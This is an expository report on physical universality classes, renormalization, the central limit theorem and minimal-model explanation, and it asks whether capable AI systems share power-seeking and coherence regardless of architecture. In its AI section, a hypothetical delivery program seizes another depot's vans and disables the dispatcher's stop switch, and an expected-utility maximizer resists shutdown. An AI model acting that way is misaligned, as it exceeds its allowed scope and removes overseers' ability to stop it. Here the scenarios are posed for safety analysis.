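# Universality Classes and Whether Capable AI Systems Behave Alike Regardless of Architecture

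## What a universality class is, and the question about AI

In physics, a universality class is a set of systems that share the same large-scale behavior because the details in which they differ don't affect it. The standard example is a fluid and a magnet. Carbon dioxide in a pressure vessel consists of molecules that fly about and collide, while a magnetic crystal consists of atoms fixed on a lattice, with quantum-mechanical forces between them. Yet each has a special temperature near which it follows a power law, and the exponent is the same for both, about 0.326. Leo Kadanoff, a physicist who worked out part of the theory in the 1960s, remarked in *Innovations in Statistical Physics* (2014) that scientists now apply the phrase "universality class" to many things besides the phase transitions it originally described. The question about artificial intelligence is whether sufficiently capable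 systems also form a universality class, behaving alike in certain respects whatever their internal design.

### Critical points and exponents

A phase transition is a change from one form of matter to another, as when water boils. At ordinary pressure, water's density drops abruptly by a factor of more than a thousand when it boils. If the temperature and pressure rise together so that liquid and vapor stay in contact, the liquid becomes less dense, the vapor becomes denser, and the difference between them shrinks. At one particular temperature and pressure, called the critical point, the difference vanishes and the liquid and vapor become indistinguishable. Thomas Andrews discovered the critical point in carbon dioxide in 1869, and Kadanoff (2010), in *Theories of Matter*, puts it at 31.1 °C and 73 atmospheres. The clear fluid turns milky there because patches of higher and lower density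 grow large enough to scatter light.

Magnets have critical points too. As a magnet warms, its magnetization weakens until, at a certain temperature, it reaches zero. Pierre Curie studied this in iron about thirty years after Andrews' work and noticed the resemblance to fluids, as Pelissetto and Vicari (2002) recount in *Critical Phenomena and Renormalization-Group Theory*. The most important magnets here are uniaxial ones, whose magnetization can point only one way or the other along a single axis.

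To compare such different materials, physicists choose an order parameter for each transition, a quantity that is zero on the disordered side and nonzero on the ordered side. In a magnet it is the magnetization, and in a fluid it is the difference between the density and its value at the critical point. Rodriguez (2021), in *Idealizations and Analogies*, gives the example of an alloy of two elements. The two kinds of atom alternate on the lattice when the alloy is cold and occupy sites at random when it is hot, so the order parameter is the departure from randomness.

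Just below the critical temperature T_c, the order parameter in all three cases follows the same formula:

order parameter ≈ B × t^β, where t = (T_c − T) / T_c

Here t is the distance from the critical temperature as a fraction of that temperature, B is the amplitude, a constant that depends on the material, and β is a critical exponent, which determines how steeply the order parameter falls to zero. With an exponent of 0.326, bringing a fluid ten times closer to its critical temperature makes its density gap about 2.1 times smaller. With an exponent of 1/2, the gap would become about 3.2 times smaller.

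Theorists expected the value 1/2 for a long time. Johannes van der Waals' theory of fluids (1873) implies it, and so do the later theories in which each particle responds only to the average effect of its neighbors. Andrews' own data were already closer to 1/3. In 1945 E. A. Guggenheim compared seven fluids and found that 1/3 fitted them reasonably well and 1/2 clearly did not. According to Kadanoff, few people worried about the mismatch because no rival theory gave any other number.

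Modern calculations are far more precise. Campostrini, Pelissetto and colleagues (1999), in *Improved high-temperature expansion and critical equation of state of three-dimensional Ising-like systems*, expanded the equations of simple lattice models in powers of the inverse temperature and obtained β = 0.32648, with an uncertainty of 0.00018. Chang, Dommes and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping the 3d Ising Stress Tensor*, calculated two other exponents without a lattice, by working out which values are mathematically consistent with a theory that looks the same at every magnification. They obtained ν = 0.62997, which describes how fast the typical patch grows near the critical point, and η = 0.03630, which describes how fluctuations at distant places relate to each other. In three dimensions, the standard relation β = ν(1 + η)/2 then gives β = 0.3264. This agrees with the lattice result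 within the stated error, although the two methods have little in common.

These lattice models descend from the Ising model, which physicists devised in the 1920s as a simplified model of a magnet. At each site of a regular grid is an arrow that points up or down, and neighboring arrows have lower energy when they point the same way. The model includes no electrons or moving atoms. If "up" means "a molecule is here" and "down" means "this spot is empty", the same equations describe a gas whose molecules can sit only at grid sites. Pelissetto and Vicari admit that this is a crude picture of any real fluid, but they say its critical exponents are exactly those of the real fluid.

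### What the members of a class share

Members of a class share their exponents and certain ratios and curves that physicists can build from the measurements, but they differ in critical temperature and in the amplitude B. The critical temperature is 17 °C for xenon and −229 °C for neon. Even fluids and uniaxial magnets differ in the smaller correction terms, because a magnet has an exact symmetry between up and down and a fluid has no exact counterpart.

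The agreement also holds only near the critical point, and how near depends on the material. Iron fluoride (FeF2) is a uniaxial antiferromagnet, a crystal in which neighboring atomic magnets point in opposite directions. According to *Critical exponents of a three dimensional weakly diluted quenched Ising model*, experiments confirm that it shows Ising behavior at temperatures within about 10% of its transition temperature. Farther from the critical point, a substance's behavior depends on its chemistry again.

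For systems whose parts interact only over short distances, the class depends mainly on the number of dimensions of space and the number of components of the order parameter. A density or a magnetization along a fixed axis has one component, while a magnetization free to turn within a plane has two, and the exponent β is then about 0.348 in three dimensions. Superfluid helium, which flows without friction, is in the same class as these two-component magnets. The number of dimensions makes a bigger difference to β. In two dimensions the Ising model has β = 1/8, and a real crystal made of weakly connected layers can come close to that. *Field-rigid Ising antiferromagnetism with giant spin-flip fields in Van der Waals UOTe* (2026) reports neutron measurements on such a crystal that gave a best fit of 0.1385, or 0.128 as an average over several choices of temperature range.

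So universality leaves room for many classes, and it is not always obvious beforehand which details will matter. If nonmagnetic zinc randomly replaces some of the iron in iron fluoride, the crystal still has three dimensions and a single axis, but this microscopic change alters the exponent markedly. Experiments on the diluted crystal found no temperature range in which it behaved like the pure one. Physicists use the renormalization group to sort the details that matter from those that do not. This procedure repeatedly averages out small-scale detail and rescales what is left.

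The measurements are messier than the calculations. *Ising Universality in Three Dimensions*, a computer-simulation study, lists experimental exponents, many of them for mixtures of two liquids, where the order parameter is the difference in composition between the layers they separate into. Perfluoroheptane with carbon tetrachloride gives 0.324, and the magnet U3P4 gives 0.315, both consistent with theory. But carbon dioxide with decane gives 0.368, and another mixture gives 0.289 with a quoted error of only 0.006. Most physicists would attribute such outliers to the difficulty of getting close enough to the critical point, and that is probably right, though the judgment relies on the theory. A single measured exponent can also be too little to identify a class. *Imaging the Néel vector switching in the monolayer antiferromagnet MnPSe3* (2021) reports a fitted exponent of 0.29 ± 0.01 for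 a thick crystal of the compound. This is nearer to the Ising value of 0.3265 than to 0.348, but those two values are too close together for the exponent alone to settle the crystal's class, so the case for the Ising class depended on other features of the data.

Universality also lacks a mathematical proof, even in its best-understood setting, where it is very well supported. Reehorst's *Region bounds, error margins and certified positivity in the numerical conformal bootstrap* (October 2026) proved the first bounds on the three-dimensional Ising exponents that meet the standard of a theorem. The bounds rest on explicit assumptions about the theory, and they are wide: ν lies between 0.565 and 0.690, and η between 0.011 and 0.080. By the relation above, this puts β between roughly 0.29 and 0.37, which excludes van der Waals' 1/2. Reehorst also notes that nobody has proved that the same theory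 describes the Ising model and the liquid–vapor critical point. Physicists believe it does because the renormalization group explains why it would and because the numbers keep agreeing.

### The question about AI

Much of the theory about advanced AI concerns an idealized agent that maximizes expected utility. Utility is a numerical measure of how good the agent considers an outcome, and expected utility is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For example, a program might have to send a van across a city. The motorway takes 30 minutes with probability 0.8 and 90 minutes with probability 0.2, which averages 42 minutes. The back road always takes 45. The program picks the motorway if its utility falls by one point with each minute, but the back road if its utility depends only on whether the van arrives within an hour. The idealized agent makes every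 choice this way, and theorists can prove things about it without knowing what it runs on.

On the surface, real AI systems resemble this idealized agent about as little as carbon dioxide resembles arrows on a grid. A modern system is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with up to billions or trillions of adjustable numbers. Training adjusts those numbers step by step until the outputs score well on some objective, such as predicting the next word of a text. Nobody writes a utility function into the network, and an engineer who inspects it finds arrays of numbers with no labeled list of goals.

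That comparison is the reason to bring in universality. Physicists can learn about fluids from the Ising model, which does not resemble them, because both belong to the same class. If capable AI systems formed a universality class that included the idealized agent, people could learn about those systems by studying the agent, even though it looks nothing like them. The philosophers Robert Batterman and Collin Rice have given the best-known account of how a caricature of a system can explain its behavior, though other philosophers dispute it. Without such a universality class, someone still has to show that a theorem about the idealized agent applies to anything a company has built.

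To ask the question properly one needs a few terms, and in discussions of AI people use most of them loosely.

An optimizer is a system whose outputs are selected, by search or by training, for scoring well on some objective. A chess program that examines millions of continuations and plays the best one is an optimizer by search. A language model is an optimizer by training, because training kept the adjustments that raised its score. A pocket calculator is not an optimizer in either sense. The definition is deliberately weak and does not imply that a trained network pursues a goal of its own when someone uses it.

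In this report, a capable system is one that can complete a wide range of difficult tasks at least as well as skilled people. A system that can debug software, plan an experiment and negotiate a contract is capable in this sense, but a program that can only play chess is not, even if it beats grandmasters. The definition is based only on results because if it also required consistent goals, the claim that capable systems are consistent would be true by definition.

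Architecture is the internal design of a system, as distinct from its training data and objective. A recurrent network processes a text one word at a time and updates a running summary as it goes. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, lets each position in the text draw directly on all the earlier ones. An engineer can train both on the same books to predict the next word, so that only the architecture differs.

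Coherence is the degree to which a system's choices fit the consistent pursuit of one set of preferences, and there is more than one way to measure it. One test is whether any utility function can rank the options the way the system does. If the van program prefers the motorway to the back road, the back road to the ferry, and the ferry to the motorway, it fails this test because its preferences run in a circle. Another test is to give the program the same choice ten times and count how often its answer changes. A program that has the same circular preferences every time passes the second test perfectly but fails the first, so a claim that AI systems grow more coherent means little without a stated measure.

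Power-seeking is acting to keep or gain the ability to achieve many different outcomes, for example by acquiring resources or avoiding shutdown. The van program would be seeking power if, with only today's parcels to deliver, it took control of a second depot's vans or disabled the switch that lets a dispatcher stop it. It could do this without valuing power for its own sake, because having more vans and running without interruption help with nearly any delivery target. The worry about power-seeking in AI starts from the idea that resources and continued operation help with nearly any goal.

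The question is whether sufficiently capable AI systems form a universality class with respect to coherence and power-seeking. If they do, differences such as architecture are irrelevant to these two behaviors once systems are capable enough. The systems could still differ in other ways. Xenon and neon share an exponent but reach their critical points 246 degrees apart. Similarly, two AI systems might both tend to acquire resources but begin to show it at quite different levels of ability. There might also be several classes, separated by some feature of training as magnets are by dimension. The diluted iron fluoride example shows that intuition can be a poor guide to which features separate the classes.

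The answer determines whether conclusions about one kind of system apply to the next. Suppose a developer tests a model thoroughly, finds that it accepts being switched off, and a year later releases a successor with a new architecture. If architecture doesn't affect that behavior and the features that do are unchanged, the old result is good evidence about the new model. Otherwise, the developer and everyone who relied on the result have to start again. The same conditions apply to worrying conclusions, such as an argument that an expected-utility maximizer would resist shutdown.

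The answer also matters for remedies. Xenon and neon have very different critical temperatures but the same critical exponent. If power-seeking is similarly independent of architecture, redesigning the network will not remove it, and safety researchers would do better to look for the few features that do affect it. If power-seeking depends on the details of the system, researchers have many more ways to prevent it, but much less reason to trust that what worked on the last system will work on the next.

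## How averaging out detail shows what does not matter

The renormalization group sorts details by what happens to them under repeated averaging and rescaling. Differences between two systems that shrink towards zero cannot affect their large-scale behavior, while differences that grow do. The name is misleading, because averaging is irreversible and a group in mathematics must include a way to reverse each of its operations.

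### The averaging step

Kadanoff proposed such a step for the Ising model in 1966. His illustration starts with 81 arrows on a square grid. The step divides the grid into nine three-by-three blocks and replaces each block with a single arrow that points the way most of its nine arrows point. The new arrows are three times as far apart as the old ones, so measuring distance in units three times as long puts neighboring arrows one unit apart again. The result looks like a smaller Ising model.

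The new arrows influence each other, because the old arrows on either side of a block's border did. So one can look for the Ising model, at some temperature and in some magnetic field, that behaves like the grid of blocks. Kadanoff argued that near the critical point its temperature and field follow from the old ones by simple proportion:

t′ = b^(y_t) × t

h′ = b^(y_h) × h

Here t is the fractional distance from the critical temperature, h is the magnetic field, and b is the factor by which the unit of length grows (3 in the example). The numbers y_t and y_h need a separate calculation. Proportionality is reasonable because a system at its critical point has t = 0, and a change of description should leave it there.

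This step gave relations between the critical exponents but not their values. One obstacle was that single arrows in the original model interact only with their nearest neighbors, while blocks also interact with second neighbors and in groups of four. Around 1970 Kenneth Wilson dealt with this by allowing every possible interaction from the start and giving each a number, called a coupling, for its strength. The Ising model is then the special case in which nearly all the couplings are zero.

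With Wilson's change, every possible system is a point in a space with one coordinate for each coupling. The averaging step moves each point to another point in the same space. Butterfield and Bouatta (2014), in *Renormalization for Philosophers*, remark that philosophers tend to think of a scientific explanation as accounting for a single event or law. With renormalization, physicists instead study a whole space of theories at once and work out what large parts of it have in common.

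Wilson also repeated the step indefinitely. The points then trace out paths, which physicists call a flow, and many of the paths lead to a fixed point, a system that the step leaves unchanged. Each step divides the correlation length, which is the typical size of a patch of aligned arrows, by b in the new units. At a fixed point this length must also stay the same, so it is either zero or infinite. It is zero at the fixed points for ordinary phases of matter and infinite at a critical fixed point. An infinite correlation length means that there are patches of every size and the system looks the same however far one zooms out.

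A simpler system shows a whole flow with one number. Liu (2024), in *How to do Renormalization*, takes a triangular grid and colors each site black with probability p, independently of the others. If p is large enough, the black sites form a connected cluster that goes on forever. To find the threshold, group the sites into triangles of three and color a triangle black if at least two of its sites are black. All three are black with probability p³, and exactly two are black with probability 3p²(1 − p), so the new probability is

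p′ = p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = p²(3 − 2p)

Starting from 0.6, repeated steps give 0.648, 0.716, 0.803, 0.899 and 0.972, approaching 1, an entirely black grid. Starting from 0.4, they approach 0. Between 0 and 1, only p = 1/2 stays unchanged, so the threshold is 1/2. Close to it, each step multiplies the distance from 1/2 by 3/2 and the unit of length by √3, so the typical cluster size grows as the distance from the threshold to the power −1.355, where 1.355 is ln √3 / ln (3/2). The accepted value is 4/3, or about 1.333. The small error arises because two black triangles can touch without their black sites being connected.

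### Relevant and irrelevant details

Close to a fixed point, every small difference follows the same kind of rule as t and h. Let u be the size of one particular difference between a system and the fixed point. A step that enlarges the unit of length by a factor b changes it to

u′ = b^y × u

The factor has the form b^y because enlarging the unit by b twice must have the same effect as enlarging it by b² once. For the rule to hold, u usually has to be a combination of several couplings, chosen so that the step just multiplies the combination by a number.

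A detail is relevant if y is positive, because u then grows with each step, and irrelevant if y is negative, because u then shrinks. When b = 2, ten steps multiply u by 1,024 if y = 1 and divide it by 1,024 if y = −1. If y is zero, the detail is marginal, and only a more accurate calculation can show whether u grows or shrinks.

A universality class is the set of systems that flow to the same fixed point. Its members may start far apart in the space of couplings, but they differ only in ways that shrink away as detail is averaged out. A system reaches a critical fixed point only if all its relevant quantities are zero, so experimenters adjust the temperature and the field to bring the sample to its critical point. The settings they need depend on the material's initial couplings, which is why xenon and neon have such different critical temperatures. Both materials still have the same critical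 exponents, because these depend only on the flow around the fixed point they share.

In the Ising example, the physicist could have used two-by-two blocks or a different rule for picking the new arrow. According to Fradkin (2023), in *Field Theoretic Aspects of Condensed Matter Physics*, such choices about how to average move the fixed point in the space of couplings but do not change the exponents. To show that architecture is irrelevant in this sense, someone would need a counterpart of the averaging step for AI systems under which differences in architecture shrink.

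### The central limit theorem

The central limit theorem in probability works the same way, and here one can do all the mathematics exactly. If a distribution has finite variance, the sum of many independent draws from it, properly centered and rescaled, approaches the bell-shaped normal distribution, whatever the original distribution looked like. The mathematical physicist Giovanni Jona-Lasinio reformulated the theorem as a renormalization calculation in the 1970s, and his *Renormalization Group and Probability Theory* gives a short version.

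In this example, the "system" is a probability distribution. Each averaging step draws two independent values, adds them, and divides the sum by √2. Adding merges the pair into a block, and dividing rescales the result. The sum has twice the variance of a single draw, so dividing by √2 restores the original variance. After ten steps, each value combines 2^10 = 1,024 of the original draws.

The easiest way to follow the distribution is through its cumulants, a series of numbers that describe its shape. The first cumulant is the mean and the second is the variance. The third measures how lopsided the distribution is, and the fourth measures how heavy its tails are compared with those of a normal distribution. For a random quantity X, the cumulants κ_1, κ_2, κ_3 and so on are the coefficients in the expansion

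ln E[e^(sX)] = κ_1 s + κ_2 s²/2! + κ_3 s³/3! + …

where E means the average over the distribution. For two independent quantities, the average of e^(s(X+Y)) is the product of the two separate averages. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the cumulants simply add.

Adding two draws from the same distribution therefore doubles every cumulant. Dividing by √2 then divides the m-th cumulant by (√2)^m, which is 2^(m/2). Together the two operations give the rule that Ashworth, Liò and Caso (2025), in *Symmetry and Generalisation in Neural Approximations of Renormalisation Transformations*, use:

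κ_m′ = 2^(1 − m/2) × κ_m

This is the rule for u with b = 2 and y = 1 − m/2. The mean has y = 1/2, so it is relevant and grows by a factor of √2 at each step. The variance has y = 0 and stays the same. The third cumulant has y = −1/2 and the fourth has y = −1, so both shrink, and higher cumulants shrink faster.

The exponential distribution with mean 1, which describes the waiting time until a radioactive atom decays, is strongly lopsided. Its variance is 1, so its skewness equals its third cumulant, which is 2, and its excess kurtosis equals its fourth cumulant, which is 6. Both are zero for a normal distribution.

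| Steps | Draws combined | Mean | Variance | Skewness | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.41 | 1 | 1.41 | 3 |
| 5 | 32 | 5.66 | 1 | 0.354 | 0.188 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 32 | 1 | 0.0625 | 0.006 |

The theorem requires centering the sum because the mean would otherwise grow. Subtracting the mean sets the one relevant quantity to zero, just as an experimenter sets a magnet to its critical temperature. The variance determines only the width of the normal distribution that the sums approach, and no other feature of the original distribution affects that limit.

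A coin toss that counts as +1 for heads and −1 for tails is very different from a waiting time. It has only two possible values, no skewness, and an excess kurtosis of −2. An exponential waiting time exceeds its mean by more than two standard deviations about 5% of the time, which a single coin toss cannot do. After ten steps, the probability of exceeding the mean by that much is about 2.4% for the waiting time and 2.1% for the coin, compared with 2.3% for the normal distribution. *Multiscale Structure in Eco-Evolutionary Dynamics* (2015) works through the coin example and shows that the bell shape is recognizable after four steps. A biased coin also produces a bell, but with a different center.

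*Renormalization-group perspective on spontaneous stochasticity* (2026) points out that the shrinking cumulants still matter in practice, because they determine how fast the sums become normal and what error remains. Skewness shrinks most slowly, by a factor of √2 each time the number of draws doubles, so halving it takes four times as many draws.

The cumulant calculation assumes that all cumulants exist, but the usual proof, which uses Fourier transforms, needs only a finite variance. Without a finite variance, the result fails.

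### Where the class ends

Suppose a lamp stands one meter from an endless straight wall, and someone points it at the wall in a random direction. Half the time the spot of light lands within a meter of the point on the wall nearest the lamp. But when the beam is almost parallel to the wall, the spot lands very far away, and this happens often enough that the variance of its position is infinite. The position follows the Cauchy distribution, with density 1/(π(1 + x²)), where x is the position along the wall in meters, measured from the point nearest the lamp.

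The sum of two independent draws from this distribution also has a Cauchy distribution, but one twice as wide. Dividing the sum by √2 therefore makes the distribution √2 times wider at each step. After ten steps, the central half reaches 32 meters to each side, and the distribution keeps widening without becoming any more like a normal distribution. Dividing by 2 at each step instead leaves the distribution unchanged, so the average position of 1,024 spots is exactly as unpredictable as the position of one.

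So the Cauchy distribution is also a fixed point, but of a step with a different rescaling. Calvo, Cuchí and colleagues (2010), in *Generalized Central Limit Theorem and Renormalization Group*, worked out the general case. For any α above 0 and up to 2, dividing the sum by 2^(1/α) gives a family of fixed points. The normal distribution has α = 2 and the Cauchy distribution has α = 1. Below 2, α depends on how slowly the tails of the starting distribution fall off, and most of that distribution's other features disappear as before. The distribution collapses to a single point if the divisor is too large for the tails, and it spreads without limit if the divisor is too small.

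The theorem also requires the draws to be independent, and near a critical point they are not. Jona-Lasinio illustrates this with a simplified magnet whose arrows are grouped into pairs, pairs of pairs, and so on, with arrows in the same block tending to agree. Distant arrows influence each other more strongly when a number c, which lies between 1 and 2, is larger. At high temperatures this influence is too weak to matter, and the total magnetization of a large block follows the central limit theorem. At the critical temperature, if the total is divided by √2 each time the block size doubles, its variance grows without limit. The right divisor is 2/√c, which is larger than √2.

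With the new divisor, the limit is still a normal distribution if c is greater than √2. If c is slightly smaller than √2, the normal distribution becomes unstable and a different fixed point replaces it. *Law without law or "just" limit theorems?* (2018) likewise describes critical points as cases that need their own limit theorem. Near their critical points, the fluid and the magnet have parts that are too strongly correlated for the central limit theorem to apply, but most details still disappear under averaging.

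### Calculating a measured exponent

The three-dimensional Ising model has two relevant quantities at its critical fixed point, the magnetic field h and the temperature difference t. Their y values follow from the scaling dimensions of the magnetization and the energy, respectively. A scaling dimension describes how quickly fluctuations in a quantity become unrelated as the distance between two places increases. Chang and colleagues calculated 0.518149 for the magnetization and 1.412625 for the energy. Fradkin gives y as the number of dimensions of space minus the scaling dimension, so y_h = 3 − 0.518 = 2.482 and y_t = 3 − 1.413 = 1.587.

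The exponent β, which governs how the magnetization vanishes, now follows in a few lines. Let m be the magnetization per site and N the number of sites. The energy that the magnet has because of the field is proportional to h × N × m, and it has to be the same whether one counts single arrows or blocks:

h × N × m = h′ × N′ × m′

A block with sides of length b contains b³ sites, so N′ = N/b³. The field becomes h′ = b^(2.482) × h. Substituting both gives

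m = b^(2.482 − 3) × m′

Now choose the block size so that the averaged system sits at some fixed distance t₀ from its critical temperature, where t₀ is the same in every case. Since t′ = b^(1.587) × t, this requires b = (t₀/t)^(1/1.587). The magnetization m′ of the averaged system is then a fixed number, because its distance from the critical temperature no longer depends on t. Putting this b into the equation for m gives

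m = m′ × (t/t₀)^((3 − 2.482)/1.587)

The exponent is 0.518/1.587, or about 0.326, the value that fluids and uniaxial magnets share. The constants m′ and t₀ vary by material and together determine its amplitude B.

The calculation also explains why a fluid reaches its critical point only at one temperature and one pressure. Two relevant quantities must be zero, so an experimenter has to adjust both temperature and pressure. The remaining couplings, such as the forces between second neighbors, need no adjustment because averaging out detail shrinks them.

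### Why there are several classes

Averaging preserves a system's dimension and symmetry at every step. Blocks in a three-dimensional crystal still fill three dimensions. If up and down are equivalent in the crystal, they are also equivalent in the grid of blocks. Arrows that are free to turn within a plane average to arrows that can do the same. Systems that differ in dimension or symmetry therefore generally flow to different fixed points. *Relating Theories via Renormalization* (Kadanoff, 2011) describes each kind of order in matter as having its own fixed point.

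The effect of dimension is visible in an equation that Fradkin takes from the work of Wilson and Michael Fisher. Let g be the strength with which fluctuations in the order parameter interact, and let D be the number of dimensions. As the scale of averaging increases, g changes at a rate of

(4 − D) × g − (3/2) × g²

In more than four dimensions both terms are negative, so the interaction shrinks to zero and van der Waals' exponent of 1/2 would be correct. Below four dimensions, a weak interaction grows until the two terms cancel at g = (2/3)(4 − D), a new fixed point with new exponents. Near this point, differences in g shrink with exponent y = −(4 − D), or −1 in three dimensions, so two materials with different values of g end up behaving alike.

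The equation is accurate only when D is close to 4, and is rough at D = 3. There it gives 0.583 for the exponent ν, while the precise value is 0.630 and theories without fluctuations give 1/2. Bonanno, Cappelli and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking the Ising Universality Class in 3 ≤ d < 4 dimensions*, calculated ν and other exponents to about one part in a thousand across the whole range. Their calculation shows how the exponents depend on dimension, although fractional dimensions don't exist in the laboratory.

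The range of the forces also matters. In Jona-Lasinio's simplified magnet, c controls how far an arrow's influence reaches, and changing c alone can replace a normal limit with a non-normal one. The rule about dimension and symmetry therefore applies only to short-range forces.

Other relevant details are less obvious, such as the zinc that alters the exponent of iron fluoride without changing its dimension or symmetry. The physicist A. B. Harris explained the zinc's effect in 1974. Randomly placed zinc atoms make the critical temperature vary slightly from place to place. In a block of b³ sites these variations partly cancel, and their average shrinks as b^(−1.5), as in the central limit theorem. But the renormalization step magnifies any temperature difference by b^(1.587). Since 1.587 is slightly more than 1.5, the effect of the zinc grows with block size.

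### How close a system has to be

All these results describe what happens after many steps. The distribution of the sum of two waiting times is still clearly lopsided, although it approaches a normal distribution as more waiting times are added. Real materials allow only a limited number of useful steps. In a crystal 1,000 atoms across, the block size can double about ten times before one block fills the whole sample.

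Distance from the critical temperature is usually the tighter limit. If t = 0.01, the temperature difference grows to about 1 after only about four doublings, when the blocks are 18 sites wide. By then the flow has carried the system away from the critical fixed point. With the rough value y = −1, an irrelevant detail still has about one eighteenth of its original size and can show up in a precise measurement. Closer to the critical point, the blocks can double more times before the system leaves the fixed point, so less of the detail remains.

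*The Ising universality class in dimension three* (2017) uses calculations and simulations that run from the critical point to infinite temperature. An exponent fitted to a narrow range of temperatures depends on the range chosen, and it approaches the shared value only as the temperature approaches the critical point. How close the temperature must be depends on how large the irrelevant differences were at the start, so the width of the universal region varies between materials.

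## Why a caricature can explain, and the dispute about it

The Ising model contains no molecules, yet physicists use it to understand carbon dioxide. The philosophers Robert Batterman and Collin Rice argue in *Minimal Model Explanations* (2014) that such a model explains because someone can show that the details separating it from real systems make no difference to the behavior in question. They reject the more natural account, that the model explains by getting a few important things about carbon dioxide right and leaving out the rest. If they are right, even a model as different from its subject as the idealized agent is from a neural network could explain something, provided someone showed that the differences don't affect the behavior being explained.

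They call these caricatures minimal models. A minimal model shares almost no detail with real systems yet reproduces their large-scale behavior.

### A fluid made of hopping particles

Batterman and Rice's main example is the lattice gas automaton, a simulated fluid with simple rules. Particles sit on the points of a hexagonal grid, where every point has six neighbors, and each particle faces one of the six. At each time step, every particle moves one point in the direction it faces. If particles meet and their momenta cancel, as when two collide head-on, each turns 60 degrees. Otherwise they keep their directions.

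Unlike the particles in the lattice gas, water molecules move at many different speeds in every direction and attract each other at a distance. But averaged over thousands of particles and many ticks, the lattice gas flows like a real fluid. McKenna's *Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations* describes a comparison, published by Kadanoff and two colleagues in 1989, in which the lattice gas reproduced the parabolic profile of smooth flow through a pipe. In this profile, the fluid moves fastest in the middle, at three quarters of that speed halfway to the wall, and hardly at all at the wall itself.

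A short calculation shows where the parabola comes from. Take a steady flow through a flat channel of half-width a, and let y be the distance from the midline. The pressure pushes each unit of fluid forward with the same force G. The fluid within distance y of the midline therefore receives a total push proportional to y. Since it isn't speeding up, friction with the fluid farther out must cancel that push. Friction is proportional to how sharply the speed v changes across the channel, and the constant of proportionality is the viscosity μ:

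μ × dv/dy = −G × y

v = (G / 2μ) × (a² − y²)

The molecules affect the flow only through the viscosity μ. Honey is much more viscous than water and flows much more slowly under the same pressure, but its velocity profile has the same shape. In this respect, viscosity is like the amplitude B of a magnet, which varies between materials while the exponent stays the same.

The calculation relies on three features that the lattice gas and real fluids share. Particles influence only their neighbors (locality), so friction depends only on how the speed changes nearby. Collisions preserve the number of particles and their total momentum (conservation), so the momentum from the push must pass to other particles. The fluid has no preferred direction (symmetry), so a single viscosity applies in every direction.

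Removing one of these features, symmetry, changes the large-scale flow. An earlier lattice gas used a square grid with four directions, and its large-scale flow depended on how the flow was aligned with the grid. Six directions are enough to make the averaged flow look the same whichever way it runs. Some real substances also lack this symmetry. Povich (2016), in *Minimal Models and the Generalized Ontic Conception of Scientific Explanation*, gives the example of liquid crystals, whose molecules are often rod-shaped and line up. The ordinary equations of fluid flow need extra terms to describe liquid crystals properly.

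### Irrelevance as the explanation

Batterman and Rice separate the question of how accurate a model must be to explain anything from the question of what makes it explanatory. Most philosophical accounts answer both together by saying that a model explains because it accurately represents the features that matter, whether these are causes, mechanisms or mathematical structure. Batterman and Rice call these common-features accounts.

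The version closest to their own view is minimalist idealization, which the philosophers Michael Weisberg and Michael Strevens have defended in different forms. On this view, a good simplified model drops the causes that make no difference and explains through the ones it keeps. Strevens discusses Boyle's law, by which halving the volume of a gas doubles its pressure. Textbooks derive the law by pretending that molecules never collide. In air they collide billions of times a second, but the law comes out the same either way, so leaving out the collisions shows that they don't matter to it.

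Batterman and Rice accept that the lattice gas shares locality, conservation and symmetry with water. But they think that someone who merely lists these features has left three questions open:

- Why are these features necessary for the behavior to occur?
- Why do the remaining details, such as the shape of the molecules, make no difference?
- Why do such different fluids have these features in common?

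Batterman and Rice answer all three questions by working out the universality class through repeated averaging. The details that averaging removes are irrelevant, and the features that remain are necessary. They regard the explanation of why members of the class share these features as a by-product. On their account, the lattice gas helps to explain the flow of water because the same analysis puts both in one class.

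Weisberg and Strevens could accept every step of that analysis. They would treat it as evidence that the modeler had kept the right causes, and would still say that those causes explain the behavior. Batterman and Rice hold instead that the explanation is the demonstration that the other details are irrelevant.

### Lange's objections

Marc Lange made three objections in a reply published the following year, *On "Minimal Model Explanations"* (2015). One was that belonging to the same class is a symmetrical relation, so if it lets the lattice gas explain the behavior of water, then water should explain the behavior of the lattice gas just as well. Scientists don't use water to explain the lattice gas.

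McKenna answers that Batterman and Rice want to explain a pattern, that many different fluids flow alike, rather than the behavior of a particular fluid. *Universality and RG Explanations* (Batterman 2017) illustrates the difference with rainbows. The sizes and shapes of the drops in today's shower may help explain today's rainbow, but a list of the drops in every shower ever would not explain why rainbows keep the same spacing of colored bows when the drops vary so much. On McKenna's reading, the lattice gas is one more instance of the pattern, so nobody needs to say why it explains water rather than water explaining it.

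This answers Lange but changes Batterman and Rice's original thesis, which was meant to say what gives minimal models their explanatory power. If the lattice gas is just another member of the class, then the demonstration explains the pattern and the model explains nothing. The model is still useful, because anyone who knows that it belongs to the class can learn about water by studying it. Any remaining asymmetry exists only because a lattice gas is easier to analyze than a river.

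Lange also argues that the proposal is itself the kind of account it was meant to replace, because flowing to the same fixed point is a feature that all members of a class have in common. McKenna grants that they share this feature but denies that this makes the proposal a common-features account, because such an account gives the same answer to both of Batterman and Rice's questions. Flowing to a shared fixed point may be part of what makes a model explanatory, but it does not specify how accurately the model must represent a fluid.

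That reply only partly succeeds. It keeps Batterman and Rice outside a category they defined themselves. But the lattice gas plainly has to meet some accuracy conditions, since the version on a square grid fails by getting the symmetry of water wrong. A minimal model therefore has to get something right about its target. McKenna adds, more persuasively, that merely stating that two systems flow to the same fixed point explains very little without the calculation behind it. Once both sides accept this, they differ mainly over whether the calculation is part of the explanation or the reason for believing it.

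Finally, Lange thinks that Batterman and Rice ask too much. If a fluid's symmetry explains how it flows, that explanation isn't incomplete just because we can still ask why the fluid has the symmetry. McKenna replies that the three questions must be answered first. Until then, the match between the lattice gas and water could be a helpful mathematical coincidence, and nobody would know how far to trust it.

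McKenna is right that someone has to show which features are necessary and that the other details make no difference, because otherwise the match could be a coincidence. But Lange is right that no one also has to explain why different fluids have these features. Povich points out that apples, tomatoes and bowling balls all roll down a slope because they are roughly spherical. There is probably no good answer to why all three are spherical, since apples grow and bowling balls are manufactured, but their shape still explains why they roll. Povich and Lange both argue that if every fact in an explanation first needed its own explanation, almost no explanation would ever be complete.

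### Stability under changes of detail

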